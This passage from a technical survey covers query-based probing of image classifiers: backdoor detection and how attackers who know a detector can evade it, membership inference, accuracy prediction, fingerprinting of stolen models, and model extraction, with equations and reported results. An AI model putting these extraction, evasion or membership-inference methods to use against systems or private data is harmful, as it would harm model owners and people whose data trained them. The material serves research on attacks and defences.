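| MNIST digits | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Ten learned images beat ten noise images by 14 points on MNIST and by 36 to 41 points everywhere else. A single learned image was no better than noise on MNIST or on the ResNet-like networks. Much of the benefit therefore came from using images that complement one another. Noise worked well on MNIST only when the backdoors were strong. When the attacker altered just one image for every 100 it left clean, the AUC for five noise images dropped to about 60%, while the AUC for five learned images stayed above 95%.

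Kolouri and colleagues suspect that each learned image comes to contain many possible triggers, some similar enough to the real one to activate the backdoor. The tuned images in MNTD fit this explanation, since they contain small local patterns like the triggers in its shadow models.

### Unfamiliar backdoors and informed attackers

An attacker may use a backdoor that the detector was not trained on. Xu and colleagues therefore tested MNTD on other triggers: an apple, a heart, a diagonal line, a watermark and marks in the corners. Most were much larger than the squares in the shadow models. The AUC ranged from 97% to nearly 100% on MNIST and from 89% to 98% on CIFAR-10. It was above 98% for backdoors that shift every class to the next one, although every shadow model had a single target class. MNTD also detected backdoors that attackers insert by modifying a trained network, with an AUC of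 93% or more.

An attacker who knows the detector is harder to catch. With the tuned images and the metamodel's weights in hand, the attacker can add the detector's score to the training loss of the backdoored network:

min over f of L_train(f) + λ L_mal(f)

L_train measures how well the network f does its normal task and responds to the trigger as intended, and L_mal is the metamodel's score for f. Networks trained this way always evaded plain MNTD, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues designed the version with a random metamodel to counter this attack. The defender draws new random weights, keeps them secret and tunes a new set of queries, so the attacker can only train against a different random draw. This version's average AUC under attack was 89%, though it was only 76% for faint triggers on CIFAR-10. A new draw takes little extra time because the defender can reuse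 the shadow models, which account for nearly all of the 14 hours of preparation.

Kolouri and colleagues found the same weakness in their own detector. Attackers with full access to the detector could bypass it, but the evasive networks still responded to the learned images differently from clean networks. A defender who anticipated such networks could perhaps train a metamodel to recognise them.

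### Whether one image was in the training set

A backdoor changes a network's response to every image that carries the trigger. One training image among tens of thousands has a much smaller effect, mostly on the network's response to that image and others very close to it. In *Canary in a Coalmine*, Wen, Bansal and colleagues (2022) optimised queries to make this effect easier to detect.

They started from LiRA, a likelihood-ratio test by Carlini and colleagues. The outsider trains shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them have seen any given image x*. For each model, the outsider takes the probability p that it gives to the image's correct label y* and converts it to log-odds:

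φ = log( p / (1 − p) )

The outsider then fits one normal distribution to the log-odds of the models that saw the image and another to those of the models that didn't. The score for the target is the ratio of the two densities at its own log-odds φ_t:

N(φ_t; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ_t; μ_out, σ_out²)

In an invented example, the two averages are 4 and 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. A target with log-odds of 4 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second. If a different query put the averages 3 apart, a target at the first group's average would be about 90 times as likely to belong to that group as to the second. LiRA uses only the original image and simple variations of it, such as shifted copies, so it is limited to the gap those images produce.

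Canary changes the image to widen the gap. It has no metamodel, and gradient descent adjusts only the query x:

min over x of (1/n) Σᵢ L(x, y*; θᵢ^in) + (1/m) Σⱼ L_out(x, y*; θⱼ^out), with every pixel of x within ε of x*

The n models θ^in were trained on the image and the m models θ^out were not. L is −log p and L_out is −log(1 − p), so the objective is low when the first group of models assign a high probability p to the label y* and the second group assign it a low one. The version that worked best replaced both losses with the raw score for y* that the network computes before converting its scores to probabilities.

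Training shadow models on every image in question takes a lot of compute, so Wen and colleagues also tested an offline setting in which none of the shadow models were trained on the image. Gradient descent then uses only the second term, and the test measures only how unusual the target's output would be for a model that was not trained on the image.

In each CIFAR-10 run, Wen and colleagues used one network as the target and 64 as shadow models, and tested 5,000 images with ten queries each. The table shows the percentage of training images each method identified when its threshold wrongly flagged 1% of the other images.

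| Dataset | LiRA | Canary | LiRA, offline | Canary, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.8 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.9 | 56.8 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| MNIST | 4.0 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

The false-alarm rate matters because someone who accuses a company of using a private photograph needs to be right nearly every time. Of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, about 2,500 would be in the target's training set. With about 25 false accusations, LiRA would find roughly 446 of them and Canary roughly 550. This is a useful gain, but Canary would still miss more than three quarters of the training images. Adding random noise of the same size as Canary's changes gave a detection rate of 17.9%, within a tenth of a point of LiRA's, so the improvement came from the optimisation.

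### Why the queries had to stay close to the original

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 adjustable values, but the largest experiment with LiRA used only 256 shadow models. Wen and colleagues compare this to fitting a model with far more parameters than data points. When gradient descent could change the image without constraint, it easily found queries that separated the shadow models perfectly, but those queries produced random confidence values on models not used in the optimisation.

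Limiting the change to each pixel to a bound ε made the queries work on new models. The researchers set ε to 2 for CIFAR-10, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, and started each query at or very near the original image. Models trained on the same image tend to behave alike near it, so a nearby query can exploit a pattern that the target shares. Far from the image, differences between shadow models are more likely to come from chance in their individual training.

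Varying the bound ε showed the overfitting. As ε grew, the loss on the shadow models kept falling, while success on the target peaked at ε = 2, slightly above its level at ε = 1, and then dropped quickly. Using only two randomly chosen shadow models of each kind per step also helped a little, but the bound was still needed.

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) later improved on LiRA without optimising the images. Its method queries the target with ordinary variations of the image and applies a different statistical test. With 254 shadow models, it identified at least 48% more training images than LiRA at a false-alarm rate of zero. Canary's relative gain on CIFAR-10 was 23% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, an outsider might gain as much from a better test as from better images.

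Optimised images may matter more when the target returns only its top label. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) uses the outsider's own models to alter an image so that the target should mislabel it, then sends the altered image once. A target that saw the original in training is more likely to keep the correct label. Earlier label-only attacks needed about 6,000 queries per image, yet on CIFAR-100 *OSLO* identified at least seven times as many training images as they did at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential* (2026) also saves queries, by ranking candidate images before contacting the target and querying only those likely to give a clear answer.

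### Predicting accuracy

In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict facts about undocumented networks, such as their accuracy, without any of the data the networks were meant for. Research in this field usually feeds a network's weights into a metamodel. They first tried plain query tuning, which matched or beat weight-based methods on most of their benchmarks.

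However, the learned probes were no better than unoptimised ones. In one pair of benchmarks, each network stores a single picture by mapping the coordinates of a point to the pixel value there, and the task is to tell what the picture shows. The probes are therefore points rather than images. For pictures of clothing, accuracy was 80.8% with 128 learned points and 85.6% with 128 random points. For networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, learned images did about as well as synthetic pictures that look nothing like photographs.

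Kahana and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When gradient descent sets every pixel of every probe independently, it produces fine, noise-like patterns that suit the training networks and mean little to others. Their remedy, ProbeGen, computes all the probes with one shared generator:

pᵢ = G(zᵢ)

Each probe pᵢ has a short code zᵢ of 32 numbers, and gradient descent adjusts the codes, the generator G and the metamodel together. G is a stack of layers without the non-linear activation functions that ordinary networks have between layers, so it can only compute a linear function. Every probe is therefore a weighted mixture of the same few patterns, and training keeps a pattern only if it is useful across many probes. A single layer could represent the same mixtures, but earlier theoretical work found that gradient descent on a deep stack tends towards simpler solutions. For images,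 the layers are convolutional, which gives neighbouring pixels related values.

Each restriction helped. Adding activation functions to the generator widened the gap between performance on training networks and on new ones, and removing the generator widened it further. Generators without convolutions consistently did worse.

For accuracy, the benchmarks score the order in which a method ranks the networks, using Kendall's τ:

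τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of networks that the method ranks correctly, and D is the number it ranks incorrectly. A τ of 0 is no better than guessing, and a τ of 1 is a perfect ranking. In the table, StatNN takes summary statistics of each layer's weights as input, and Neural Graphs takes the whole network, represented as a graph of connected units.

| Method | Stored digits, accuracy | Stored clothing, accuracy | CIFAR-10 networks, τ | CIFAR-10 networks of varied design, τ |
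|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural Graphs | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Neural Graphs with 128 probes | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| 128 freely learned probes | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen, 128 probes | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

On the networks of varied design, ProbeGen ordered 96.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.5% for free probes and 90.9% for Neural Graphs without probes. With only 16 probes, it reached a τ of 0.926, well above that of 128 free probes.

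Part of this success comes from differences in confidence. When given the probes, accurate networks put most of the probability on a few classes, while inaccurate networks spread it more evenly. A metamodel that received only the entropy of each output reached a τ of 0.877. Accuracy therefore seems easier to infer than a property with no such obvious effect on confidence.

### Successors that need the inside of the network

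ProbeGen uses only final outputs, so an outsider could send its finished probes to a black-box target. Its successors mostly require more access.

| Method | What it reads | Usable on a black box? |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeGen | Final outputs | Yes |
| HiddenProbe | The output of every layer | No |
| ProbeX and MVProbe | The weights of one hidden layer | No |
| DSProbe | The same, plus the weights before fine-tuning | No |
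| R-DSProbe | The weights of one hidden layer, compared with a learned reference | No |

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves how many probes are enough to identify a network and introduces HiddenProbe, which reads the network's hidden layers. Comparing it with ProbeGen, which uses only the final outputs, directly measures what an outsider misses. HiddenProbe beat ProbeGen on all five benchmarks for predicting the accuracy of image classifiers, but on four of them τ rose by only about 0.01. On the fifth, which used networks trained on photographs of house numbers, τ rose from 0.873 to 0.957. So for predicting accuracy, the final outputs usually contain most of what the hidden layers would reveal.

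The other methods work directly on the network's weights, without running any images through it. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProbeX, which multiplies one layer's weight matrix X by a matrix of learned probes U and gives the product to a metamodel. *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) points out that these probes can't detect a change Z to the weights if ZU = 0, because then (X + Z)U = XU. Its method, MVProbe, adds products that use the weight matrix twice, such as XᵀXU, which can detect some of these changes.

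In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) subtract the weights that a group of networks had before fine-tuning (further training for a specific task) and probe only the difference. Their method, DSProbe, was 96.8% accurate at identifying the classes that ResNet networks had learned from, compared with 89.9% for an enlarged ProbeX and 91.1% for MVProbe. R-DSProbe, which learns what to subtract, reached 97.3%. These methods suit someone sorting through downloadable models, whose weights are public.

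### What limits transfer to the target

Some probes may have needed tighter restrictions than others partly because they had more pixel values per shadow model. Ten CIFAR-10 images for MNTD have 30,720 values, about 7.5 for each of its 4,096 shadow models. A Canary query has 3,072 values for 64 shadow models, or 48 per model. At the same image size, ProbeGen's 128 probes would have 393,216 values for a few thousand networks. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a backdoor also leaves a much stronger signal than a single training image.

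Unfamiliar triggers reduced the accuracy of backdoor detection less than unfamiliar training data or, it seems, unfamiliar architectures did. Xu and colleagues trained shadow models on Tiny-ImageNet pictures matched roughly to the CIFAR-10 classes, with camels for horses and rockets for aeroplanes. The AUC for small triggers fell from 92% to 83%. On MNIST, using digits from another collection lowered it by only about one point. These drops are smaller than the fall to chance level that *DREAM* found for kennen's architecture predictions, perhaps because a trigger works much the same way whatever the style of the pictures.

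To test new architectures, they left out one of six large designs at a time on a dogs-versus-cats task, and the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90. They give no figure for familiar architectures on this task, so it is unclear how much the change lowered the AUC. Kolouri and colleagues found that images learned on one type of network still worked on another, though less well. When the trigger's size differed between training and testing, the AUC on traffic signs was 0.80 to 0.83.

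Membership queries depend on how closely two separately trained networks agree near the image. Wen and colleagues assumed that the outsider knows the target's architecture and training procedure, a strong assumption for a commercial service. Even then, the gain over LiRA at a 1% false-alarm rate was 4.1 percentage points for wide ResNets and less than half a point for two of the other three designs tested. Wide ResNets have the most reproducible decision boundaries of the four, and those two have the least. The offline gains did not follow this order. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one example, left both methods little better than guessing, but it also cut the target's accuracy from 88% to 44%.

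For accuracy prediction, variety in architecture was less of a problem. ProbeGen's advantage over Neural Graphs without probes was largest on networks of varied design, where methods that read weights must handle layers that do not correspond between networks. Weights also depend on their values at the start of training. Horwitz and colleagues trained a linear metamodel to predict which classes a network had learned. It was right 84% of the time when all the networks started from the same weights, but 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when each started from its own random weights. Adding networks with other starting weights to the metamodel's training set made its predictions worse.

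Output-based probes avoid having to match hidden units across networks, but Kahana and colleagues note that the output probabilities must refer to the same classes in the same order in every network. An outsider who wants to predict the accuracy of a bird classifier therefore needs shadow models that classify the same kinds of birds.

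## Choosing natural photographs as probes

An outsider can search a collection of ordinary photographs for the few on which the candidate models disagree, instead of making new images by gradient descent. The search requires only a record of each candidate's outputs, not its gradients. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested this approach in *FBI* on more than 1,000 ImageNet classifiers. They used it for fingerprinting, which means recognising a particular trained model from its outputs, even after someone has modified it.

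### The models and the two tasks

Maho and colleagues started with 35 publicly available networks. ImageNet models of this kind label about 70% to 85% of photographs correctly. The researchers then made variants using about 30 modifications that take little effort and might disguise a borrowed model. Some alter the incoming photograph by compressing it as a JPEG, equalising its contrast or reducing its number of colours. Others alter the network by fine-tuning it, pruning it (setting its smallest weights to zero) or storing its weights at half the usual precision. Another modification, randomised smoothing, classifies 100 noisy copies of the photograph and returns the most common label. The researchers discarded variants that lost more than 15% of the original's accuracy, which left 1,081 models, including the originals.

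An original and its variants form a family. In the detection task, the outsider suspects one family and checks whether the target belongs to it. In the identification task, the outsider has no suspicion and must name the family. The target returns its top one, three or five classes, in order but without probabilities. The outsider can choose from 20,000 ImageNet test-set photographs.

### Eliminating candidates one photograph at a time

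Suppose first that the target is one of the 1,081 models. Before contacting it, the outsider runs every photograph through its own copy of every model and stores the outputs, about 21.6 million. To identify the target's family, it scores each photograph by the average number of families that would remain possible after seeing the target's output. It sends the target the photograph with the lowest score, discards every model whose stored output for that photograph differs from the target's, and rescores the photographs using the remaining models. It stops when these all belong to one family or when no photograph can separate them. The algorithm is greedy because it picks the best next photograph without planning ahead.

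The score is simplest when every family has a single member. If n candidates are equally likely and n_y of them would give the answer y, that answer has probability n_y/n and leaves n_y candidates. The average number left is therefore

Σ_y n_y² / n

The answer also gives information about which candidate is the target, equal to the entropy of the probabilities n_y/n. Identifying one of eight equally likely candidates takes 3 bits. The table shows how many bits one photograph provides, depending on how it divides the candidates.

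| Candidates giving each answer | Average number left | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 / 1 | (49 + 1)/8 = 6.25 | 0.54 |
| 4 / 4 | (16 + 16)/8 = 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 / 1 / 1 / 1 | (25 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8 = 3.5 | 1.55 |
| 4 / 3 / 1 | (16 + 9 + 1)/8 = 3.25 | 1.41 |
| 3 / 3 / 2 | (9 + 9 + 4)/8 = 2.75 | 1.56 |

An easy photograph typically gives a 7/1 split or no split at all. A 3/3/2 split requires a photograph that the models get wrong in different ways. The two measures can disagree. A 4/3/1 split leaves fewer candidates on average than a 5/1/1/1 split but yields less information. Choosing each photograph after seeing the previous answer also saves queries. After a 4/4 split, the next photograph only has to divide the four remaining candidates. An outsider who fixes the photographs in advance needs one that divides both groups of four.

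When detection reached a decision, it took at most three photographs, and usually one. Identification took at most five, whereas testing 35 families one after another would take at least 18 queries on average. When the target returned its top five classes, a single photograph identified 90% of the families. When it returned only its top label, the average number of queries rose by only about one for every 500 models added.

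The algorithm sometimes failed to tell apart two variants of the same original, because they gave identical answers to all 20,000 photographs. It always told different families apart. In another test, the outsider had to decide whether a model was the original or a modified version. Two photographs were enough, except that the algorithm missed pruning of the last layer for five of the 35 originals. Twenty images crafted to be sensitive to modification did much worse, missing nearly every half-precision and JPEG variant. However, the outsider with the photographs had an advantage, because it had recorded the variants' answers beforehand.

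### Recognising a variant the outsider has never seen

An operator can prune or compress by any amount, so no outsider can record every variant. Elimination then breaks down, because one changed answer is enough to discard the right candidate. Maho and colleagues therefore compared models statistically. They gave each photograph a reference class, the label that most of the known models assign to it. If the target returns only its top label, the outsider writes down 1 when that label is the reference class and 0 otherwise. For longer answers it writes down the rank of the reference class, or 0 if the class is missing. With Y as the original's record and Z as the target's, the distance between the two models is

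D = 1 − I(Y; Z) / min(H(Y), H(Z))

Suppose each model returns the reference class for 50 of 100 photographs, and the two records match on 90. Each record has an entropy of 1 bit and their mutual information is 0.53 bits, so D is 0.47. If the records matched on only 50 photographs, as they would by chance, the mutual information would be 0 and D would be 1. The outsider concludes that the target belongs to the family when D is below a threshold, which the researchers set so that 5% of unrelated models would fall below it.

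The choice of photographs made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of family members detected from top labels.

| Photographs sent | 100 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.4 | 91.5 |
| 30% that the original labels correctly, 70% that it gets wrong | 91.1 | 97.4 |
| Those on which the known models' labels vary most | 95.2 | 97.6 |

For the last row, the researchers ranked the photographs by the entropy of the known models' labels and drew at random from the top of the ranking. A hundred of these photographs did better than 200 random ones. Detection fell below 1% when the researchers used only photographs that the original model classified correctly, or only ones it misclassified. In either case, the original model's record of right and wrong answers is the same for every photograph, so its entropy is zero and its mutual information with any other record is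 also zero.

With the 30/70 mix, detection reached 95% after 160 queries for the top label, 200 for the top three classes and 250 for the top five. Surprisingly, longer answers needed more queries. Maho and colleagues explain that the outsider must estimate how often each pair of ranks occurs, and there are 4 possible pairs for the top label but 36 for the top five. The record also omits which wrong class a model returned, information that elimination uses.

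For identification, the researchers removed five originals from the outsider's collection, so that it sometimes had to abstain. Success levelled off at about 300 queries. By then the outsider no longer confused the families it knew, but it still abstained in about 10% of cases. Without the option to abstain, it was right 92.8% of the time with 100 queries and 98.2% with 500. Naming the type of modification as well was harder, because mild modifications hardly change a model's answers. Once it had identified the family, the outsider picked the right one of six types 82.5% of the time with 500 queries.

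### Photographs against crafted boundary images

Most fingerprinting methods craft their images near a decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score. Separately trained networks have different boundaries, while a modified copy roughly keeps those of the original. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, used gradient descent on the owner's model to find such images:

min over x of ReLU(Z_i(x) − Z_j(x) + k) + ReLU(max_{t≠i,j} Z_t(x) − Z_i(x))

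Z_c(x) is the model's score for class c before it converts the scores to probabilities. The loss reaches zero when class j leads class i by at least k and no other class scores higher than i. If k is too small, a slightly modified copy of the model gives a different label, and if k is too large, unrelated models give the same label. The method needs no shadow models. In the ImageNet test, ten modified copies gave the expected label on at least 90 of the 100 crafted images, and ten unrelated networks did so on at most one.

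Maho and colleagues tried boundary images on their own variants and detected 66.9% of them with 100 queries, fewer than with random photographs. The table gives the results for eight types of modification.

| Modification | Boundary images | Random photographs | Photographs with varied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JPEG compression | 100 | 92.7 | 98.8 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 92.3 | 91.4 | 97.1 |
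| Pruning all layers | 72.7 | 69.5 | 93.7 |
| Equalised contrast | 27.3 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.1 | 48.7 | 85.6 |
| Fewer colours | 9.2 | 88.0 | 99.4 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 0.5 | 85.3 | 94.1 |

Randomised smoothing was the hardest modification to detect with photographs, and boundary images detected even fewer of its variants. Smoothing combines the labels of inputs all around an image, which disturbs the area near a boundary most.

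The 0.5% for full fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with the result of Cao and colleagues, whose fully fine-tuned copy gave the expected label on every image. One likely reason is that Maho and colleagues made their boundary images with a different, faster attack, designed to change a photograph as little as possible. Such images may lie closer to the boundary than the margin k would allow. The low figures are therefore better evidence against images right at the boundary than against crafted images in general. Cao and colleagues compared their images with random points in the space of all possible images, which look like noise, so their results don't show whether crafted images work better than photographs.

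Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, repeated the comparison with an even simpler method. The owner sends the suspect model photographs that the owner's own model misclassifies and checks whether it makes the same mistakes. The researchers tested models that a thief had taken directly and copies trained on the answers of the owner's model. The table gives the percentage detected with 100 queries at a 5% false-alarm rate.

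| Stolen model | IPGuard | Random photographs | Misclassified photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken directly, then pruned | 94 | 71 | 91 |
| Copy trained on probabilities | 64 | 46 | 78 |
| Copy trained on labels | 12 | 7 | 46 |
| Copy trained on labels, adversarial version | 2 | 6 | 92 |

Crafted images did about as well as natural photographs when the thief had taken the weights, but not when the thief had trained a new network. The 92% in the last row comes from a benchmark whose stolen and unrelated models are unusually easy to tell apart by their mistakes, according to the researchers' own analysis. Le Merrer worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent. Godinot and colleagues also found that IPGuard improved by 10 percentage points on another benchmark when gradient descent started from misclassified photographs, so an outsider can combine selecting photographs with optimising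 them.

Crafted images remain common in newer work. *IrisFP* (2026) builds its fingerprints from adversarial examples. In *UniReFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) address the case where a thief replaces the final part of a stolen classifier to turn it into, for example, an object detector, which no longer returns one label per image. Their method slightly alters groups of training photographs so that the protected model detects the same classes in every image of a group, while unrelated models detect different ones. The owner then checks whether the suspect model's outputs agree within each group. However, in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found that once the operator had learned to recognise crafted images, detecting tampering took more queries with them than with ordinary images.

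### Why the choice of digits hardly mattered

These results seem to conflict with the digit experiments. In those, kennen-io's learned images beat all 100 random sets of natural digits that Oh and colleagues drew at each query budget, and accuracy varied little between the random sets (standard deviation at most about 1.2 percentage points). In *FBI*, by contrast, choosing the photographs well raised detection by 16 points.

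However, the spread among random sets is a poor guide to how much deliberate selection could gain. In *FBI*, random sets also varied little, by about 2 points around 79.4%, but the selected photographs reached 95.2%. Large random sets resemble one another because each contains about the same share of informative images. Drawing single images at random can miss the best ones. With top labels, only about 0.3% of the photographs in *FBI* could on their own settle whether a known model belonged to a family, and 100 random draws would miss all of them about three times in four. Oh and colleagues compared kennen-io only with random sets, so its better results don't show that learned images beat well-chosen natural ones. They left the selection of natural queries to future work and expected it to make a strong attack.

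Adaptive choice explains little of the 16 points, because Oh and colleagues fixed their images in advance, and so did Maho and colleagues when they selected photographs with varied labels. The adaptive algorithm needed five queries or fewer, but it also had an exact copy of every candidate, so adaptivity doesn't fully explain the low number of queries.

Accuracy matters more, at least when the target returns only labels. A typical digit network in the study by Oh and colleagues was 98.6% accurate and would mislabel one or two of 100 random digits, while an ImageNet model mislabels 15 to 30 of 100 photographs. Godinot and colleagues derived a bound that shows the effect. Let δ be the share of images on which two models disagree, α the first model's accuracy and α′ the second's. A random image separates the models with probability δ, and an image that the first model misclassifies does so with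 probability at least

(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

If two digit networks are each 98.6% accurate and disagree on 2% of digits, a random digit distinguishes them 2% of the time, and a misclassified digit does so at least 43% of the time. For two ImageNet models that are each 80% accurate and disagree on 30% of photographs, a random photograph distinguishes them 30% of the time and a misclassified one at least 50%. High accuracy makes random images nearly useless as probes but makes selecting misclassified ones more valuable, as long as the collection contains enough of them. Each of the digit networks would misclassify about 140 of 10,000 digits. Maho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle classifiers with almost perfect accuracy.

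The digit sets probably gave such similar results mainly because the metamodels received full probabilities. These differ between networks even on a digit that all of them label correctly, so almost any set of digits was informative. Output format also mattered in *FBI*, where the share of photographs that were each enough to detect a known model rose from about 0.3% with the top label to as much as 21% with the top five classes. Selection should therefore help most when the target returns only labels, the format in which 100 random digits did barely better than guessing.

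The two studies also had different aims. *FBI* recognises particular weights and their modified versions, and it treats separately trained networks as different families even if they have the same architecture. Kennen predicts properties that separately trained networks share. Suppose that four of the eight candidates in the earlier example use max-pooling, and that two photographs each split the candidates 4/4. The first puts all the max-pooling networks on one side, while the second puts two on each side. The greedy score rates the photographs equally because both yield 1 bit about which candidate is the target, but only the first shows whether the target uses max-pooling.

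To infer an architecture, an outsider would have to score each photograph by how much it reveals about the architecture, averaged over many shadow models, and then test the chosen photographs on separately trained networks. The low query counts in *FBI* don't apply to this task, because Maho and colleagues assume that the operator has borrowed a known model. They state that neither detection nor identification is possible if the operator has trained an accurate model from scratch.

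## Designing queries to copy a classifier

To copy a classifier, an outsider sends it images, records the answers and trains a new network on them. Gradients can again help to design the images. In property inference, they come from thousands of shadow models, and the outsider can reuse the resulting set of probes on many targets. A copying attack usually has no shadow models, so the outsider uses the half-trained copy instead. Its weights are known, so the outsider can compute how its output changes with each pixel. Every batch of answers improves the copy and changes which images are worth sending next.

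The most useful images to query are those on which the target and the copy disagree, because only then does the target's answer correct the copy. Before sending a query, the outsider knows the copy's answer but not the target's, so they have to predict where the two will disagree. The methods differ mainly in how they make this prediction.

### Moving images along the copy's gradient

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an outsider who sees only top labels and owns about a hundred images. The outsider has the target label this starting set S₀, trains a copy F on it, and then makes one new image from each old one:

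S_{ρ+1} = S_ρ ∪ { x + λ · sgn(∇ₓ F_y(x)) : x in S_ρ }

Here y is the target's label for x, F_y is the copy's output for that label, λ is the step size, and sgn keeps only the sign of each slope. The method is called Jacobian-based augmentation, after the matrix that holds the slope of every output with respect to every pixel.

Suppose the target labels the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5) "bright", and the copy's output for "bright" has slopes of 0.8 and −0.1 there. With λ = 0.1, the new image is (0.6, 0.4). The copy's output for "bright" is higher for this image. If the target labels it differently, that label corrects the copy in a direction in which its output was changing.

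The set doubles in every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. To limit this growth, Papernot and colleagues also tried σ ordinary rounds followed by rounds that add only κ new images each, which brings the total after ρ rounds to

n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

for n starting images. With three ordinary rounds and κ = 400, the 6,400 queries fall to 2,000. The researchers also found it useful to reverse the sign of λ every few rounds, perhaps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the permitted range, where clipping undoes the change.

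The researchers' main target was a digit classifier with 95.0% accuracy, which the online service MetaMind trained for them on MNIST. Starting from 150 MNIST test digits, the copy's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 81.2% in six rounds. Starting from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, it rose from 18.7% to 67.0%. Images of random noise did not work at all. Much of the improvement may come from having 64 times as many labelled images, so these figures don't isolate the value of the gradient.

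Papernot and colleagues wanted a copy for crafting adversarial images that would also fool the target. The copy needed decision boundaries similar to the target's, but it did not need to be accurate. In a test on traffic signs, a copy with 60.1% accuracy worked at least as well for this as copies with 71.4%.

### Choosing images on which the copy is uncertain

An outsider with a large collection of unlabelled photographs can select queries from it instead of generating images. Active learning is a family of methods for choosing which examples to label when each label costs money. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies it to copying a classifier. The outsider first queries the target with a random seed set and trains a copy on the answers. They then score the remaining photographs using only the copy, which requires no queries, and send the highest-scoring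 ones to the target. They retrain the copy and repeat the process until the query budget runs out.

The simplest score is the copy's uncertainty, which *Marich* (2023) defines as

u(x) = 1 − p(ŷ | x)

where p(ŷ | x) is the probability the copy gives to its own top label. An alternative is the entropy of all the probabilities. Suppose the copy gives one photograph probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Both have an uncertainty of 0.5, but their entropies are 1.07 and 1.5 bits, so the entropy score favours the second.

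Both scores can select many near-duplicates from the same ambiguous region, and *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* cites evidence that uncertainty works poorly for deep networks. It therefore adds two other strategies. The k-center strategy increases variety by repeatedly choosing the photograph whose probabilities are furthest from those of any photograph already chosen. If the outsider has already queried a photograph with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the uncertainty score would next select one with (0.5, 0.5), while k-center would select one with (0.1, 0.9). The adversarial strategy uses gradients to estimate the smallest change to each photograph that would flip the copy's label, then chooses the photographs that need the least change.

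An outsider who scores photographs only by the copy's uncertainty will miss those that the copy classifies confidently but wrongly. Finding them requires information from the target.

### Training a generator to find disagreement

There may be no suitable public photographs for querying some classifiers, such as those trained on rare or private images. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME; Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) trained a second network to make the queries. A similar method, *MAZE*, appeared the same year.

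A generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The outsider trains it against the copy S, with V as the target:

min over S, max over G of E_z [ L( V(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ]

The loss L measures how far the copy's answer is from the target's. Training changes the copy's weights to reduce the loss and the generator's weights to increase it. Once the copy matches the target on one kind of image, that kind no longer produces a large loss, so training pushes the generator towards other kinds.

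The choice of loss mattered a great deal. DFME adds up the absolute differences between the two networks' raw scores:

L = Σᵢ |vᵢ − sᵢ|

The target returns only probabilities, but their logarithms equal the raw scores minus a constant shared by all classes. In the networks that Truong and colleagues checked, the raw scores averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean logarithm from each logarithm recovers the scores. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have logarithms of −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, which become scores of 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88.

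On CIFAR-10, the target was a ResNet-34 with 95.5% accuracy. After 20 million queries that returned probabilities, the copy reached 88.1%. Without the mean correction, it reached 73.2%. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference between probability lists, it reached 76.7%. The gradients of that divergence shrink as the copy approaches the target, so the generator has little to learn from.

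On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the copy reached 95.2% accuracy after 2 million queries, compared with 96.2% for the target. A copy trained on the target's answers to pure noise reached 84%, so the generator accounts for only about the last 11 points.

### What a gradient estimate costs

Training the copy requires only the copy's own gradients, because the target's answer to a given image is a fixed number. Training the generator is harder. The outsider needs to know how the loss changes with the image, and the loss depends on the target. By the chain rule,

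∂L/∂θ_G = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ_G

where θ_G is the generator's weights. The outsider can compute the second factor exactly but has to estimate the first from queries. DFME does so with forward differences, a kind of finite-difference estimate:

ĝ(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ d · [ (L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)) / ε ] · uᵢ

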